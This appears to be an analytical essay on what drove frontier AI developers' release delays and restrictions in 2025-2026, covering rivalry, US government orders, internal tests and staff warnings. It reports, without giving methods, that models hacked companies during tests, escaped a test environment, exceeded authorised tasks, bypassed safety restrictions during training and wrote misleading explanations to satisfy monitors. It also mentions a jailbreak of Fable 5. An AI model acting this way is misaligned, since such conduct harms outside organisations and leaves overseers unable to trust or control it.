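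Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's best reasoning model a few weeks earlier, so the timing fits the race models. OpenAI fell behind again late that year, when Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important benchmarks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to *AI Roundup 147*, an industry newsletter. OpenAI reportedly put aside work on advertising and shopping tools, but this isn't evidence that it cut safety tests. Google, which was ahead, released Gemini 3 Deep Think at about the same time, after delaying it for safety evaluations.

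On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new framework, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Developers seldom admit so openly that rivals have influenced their safety rules.

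Yet Anthropic began holding back its most capable model, Mythos, that same month, according to its chief executive, Amodei. A developer can apparently act more cautiously even while weakening its promises.

### Models held back after internal tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws. The company considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic.

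Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. No regulator, customer or rival seems to have demanded the restriction. A shortage of computing power could also have been a reason to keep the first group small, but Anthropic chose organisations that protect critical systems, which fits the stated reason well.

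OpenAI's most cautious decisions came after the July breach of Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked a company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

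In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. It then judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and started a staged release on 3 September. OpenAI planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days, so the first stage was short. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so the lasting restriction limited what most customers could do with Astra rather than who could use it.

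On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Earlier that month, an unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment, and OpenAI had paused frontier training. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, when pressure to release would be greatest under the race models.

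Outside experts welcomed the decision but could not judge it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what staying within scope meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI's later system cards for GPT-6.2 cover this fault, so OpenAI seems to have worked on it and then continued with another model.

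Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. The announcement came 12 days after Google disclosed Gemini's three hacks and four weeks after Astra's launch. Either could have influenced Google, and the order of events can't show which did.

### Two interventions by the US government

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 has the clearest cause. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

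The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon both supplies and competes with Anthropic, so it was well placed to test Fable 5 but may have had mixed motives.

Anthropic disputed the danger of Amazon's technique, which it had seen reveal only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find those flaws without any such technique. Before launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Amazon's technique was narrower, so it doesn't contradict that result, but it shows that even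 extensive testing before launch can miss a weakness that another skilled team finds soon afterwards.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic expected the classifier to block harmless requests more often too. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

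Outside pressure led directly to a stronger safeguard. It is less clear that the public became safer, because if Anthropic was right, attackers could have found the same flaws with other models. The order also took effect before Anthropic could answer the government's concerns, as it could have in a contested review, and the letter gave no details of those concerns.

The government used export controls, which depend on where a product goes and who receives it. These controls gave officials a power over releases that the federal testing centre lacks, but they were poorly suited to the problem because an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could.

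The order also affected later models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. He had also said his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The law doesn't require that approval, but a developer that has just lost access to its best products for almost three weeks may treat it as necessary.

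In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The delay must have lasted only weeks, because GPT-5.6 was driving OpenAI's revenue growth by August.

### Anthropic's delays in the autumn

Johnson quotes Amodei as saying in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. Amodei also said that the company had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

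Anthropic kept selling new products despite these delays, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Starting training late mostly hurts a developer later, when its next model is delayed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects also continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time.

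Still, Anthropic gave up time and diverted staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

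Anthropic faced a lot of criticism before the announcement on 30 November. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. On the day of the company's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its offices called for a ban on using AI to build ever better AI. Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company did not confirm them.

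These November events cannot have caused the original decision. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October. METR's report also came later, although Anthropic may have learned of the evaluators' concerns before publication. The protests and criticism could have influenced when Amodei publicised the delay, or how he presented it.

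Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check when training begins, but whether Anthropic has made enough progress to begin is harder to check because Anthropic decides what counts as enough.

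Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news, but the rise is weak evidence that they reward caution, because they had known about the delay for a month. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares and might explain part of the rise. The price had also fallen a long way since the debut. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

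### Warnings from staff

Employees often learn of a danger before customers or regulators do. According to Business Today, Axios drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions for its report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether. Some feared that executives would put commercial interests first.

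The employees worried partly about reinforcement learning, in which a model may learn to bypass a safety restriction if doing so earns it a higher score. According to Business Standard, some advanced models also hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Staff discussed offering the most capable models only through scientific and business products.

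OpenAI told Axios it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe, which is a reason not to count every withheld release as a success.

Staff can challenge a release, but they have no right to an independent ruling. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that managers sometimes listen anyway. An employee who loses the argument can resign, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September, but then loses the access that made the warning useful.

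### What rivals copied

Competition for employees can also spread safety practices. Amodei says new recruits should tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could help where customers apply little pressure, because engineers may care about harm to strangers even if a model's buyers don't. thezvi suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

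The clearest example of one developer copying another began on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers had to slow the growth in models' capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not other developers followed, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

Both companies have since given evaluators access, though thezvi judges it to be less than they promised. Rivalry may not be the only reason OpenAI did so, because it had already given METR and Redwood Research access in July, and the White House Accord added pressure for outside review in late September.

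Slowing down has proved harder for rivals to copy than hosting outside evaluators. A few hours after Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, but they set no numerical limit or timetable and did not announce a matching delay. In Gan's model, rivals also respond only weakly when one developer slows down alone. Hosting evaluators takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, while a developer that delays for six weeks could lose the lead.

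Rivals also criticised Anthropic over how much authority it would give AI systems. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, among others, argued that people must stay in control. On 25 November, Amodei called the claim that Anthropic would surrender human control "absurd" and accused rivals of commercial and political positioning. The exchange put pressure on the companies' reputations but provided no evidence on whether a particular model was safe to release.

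### Which checks made a difference

| Decision | What came just before | Who had challenged the developer | Rivals' position | Stated cost | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens some tests and adds its clause on rivals (April 2025) | Google takes the lead in reasoning models | Testers, through the press | Google slightly ahead | None | Rivals |
| Google delays Gemini 3 Deep Think (late 2025) | Safety evaluations | No known outsider | Google ahead on important benchmarks | None | Internal tests |
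| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February 2026) | Rapid progress across the industry | The Pentagon, over a separate issue | Close enough to worry Anthropic | Pausing alone would let rivals pull ahead | Rivals |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Evidence of strong hacking ability | No known outsider | Several months behind, according to Amodei | Much of that lead | Internal tests |
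| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June 2026) | Amazon finds a way around safeguards | US government and Amazon | Other models can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic | All customers lose access for nearly three weeks | Government order |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | The order against Anthropic | US government | Anthropic's top models suspended | Loss of control over who the first customers are | Government request |
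| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages (3 September 2026) | Hugging Face breach; "Critical" finding | Outside investigators and the press | Behind Astra, according to OpenAI | Earlier training pauses | Internal tests and an incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September 2026) | Escape from a test environment; training pause | Its own researchers | Anthropic has just launched Opus 5.5 | Competitive disadvantage from the training pause | Internal tests and an incident |
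| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (30 September 2026) | Disclosure of Gemini's three hacks | Wall Street Journal | Astra already on sale | None known | Unclear |
| Anthropic pauses general releases and delays training (announced 30 November 2026) | Weak misuse classifiers; METR's review | Staff, safety researchers and protesters | A few months apart at most | Lost sales and slower internal use | Internal tests for the release pause; unclear for training |

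The evidence for what influenced releases is strongest for government action. Anthropic switched its models off on the day of the government order and restored them the day after officials lifted it, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Most of the other restrictions were consistent with earlier findings from the developer's own tests. For example, Anthropic held back general releases because of weak misuse classifiers, which matter most when the public can use a model.

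Incidents probably made developers take such findings more seriously. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the summer's disclosures, so a public incident isn't necessary for a cautious decision. OpenAI made its two Astra decisions after the Hugging Face breach, and had begun rewriting its framework in between. But public incidents were so common that nearly any decision would have followed one. Between late July and late September, the longest gap between disclosures on KTVU's list was just over six weeks.

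Customers seem to have had little influence on any of these restrictions. They had much more in 2025, when they objected to GPT-4o's flattery and later to the model's removal from ChatGPT, both of which affected them directly.

The influence of rivals is harder to judge. Google and Anthropic were ahead, by the available accounts, when they held back Deep Think and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI claimed the lead when it released Astra in stages. OpenAI shortened tests when it had just lost the lead. This pattern supports the idea that a leader has more freedom to wait. But the leading model is also usually the most dangerous, so a developer has more reason to be careful when it is ahead, even if it ignores its rivals. One exception to the pattern is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when Anthropic had just launched a new model.

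Developers give most of the reasons for their release decisions, and they have an interest in attributing a delay to caution when weak demand, scarce computing power or an ordinary fault may have contributed. The evidence on hurried testing comes largely from unnamed people, some of whom may also have disagreed with the company on many other matters.

Unannounced decisions are an even larger problem. Developers tend to publicise safety delays but not shortened testing. Suppose that in one year they delay ten models for safety reasons and shorten testing for 30. If they announce eight of the delays and journalists discover three of the shortened tests, the public record will show eight cautious decisions and three hurried ones, although hurried decisions were three times as common. Meta and xAI do not appear in the table, and outsiders can examine few decisions by a developer that publishes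 little about its testing.
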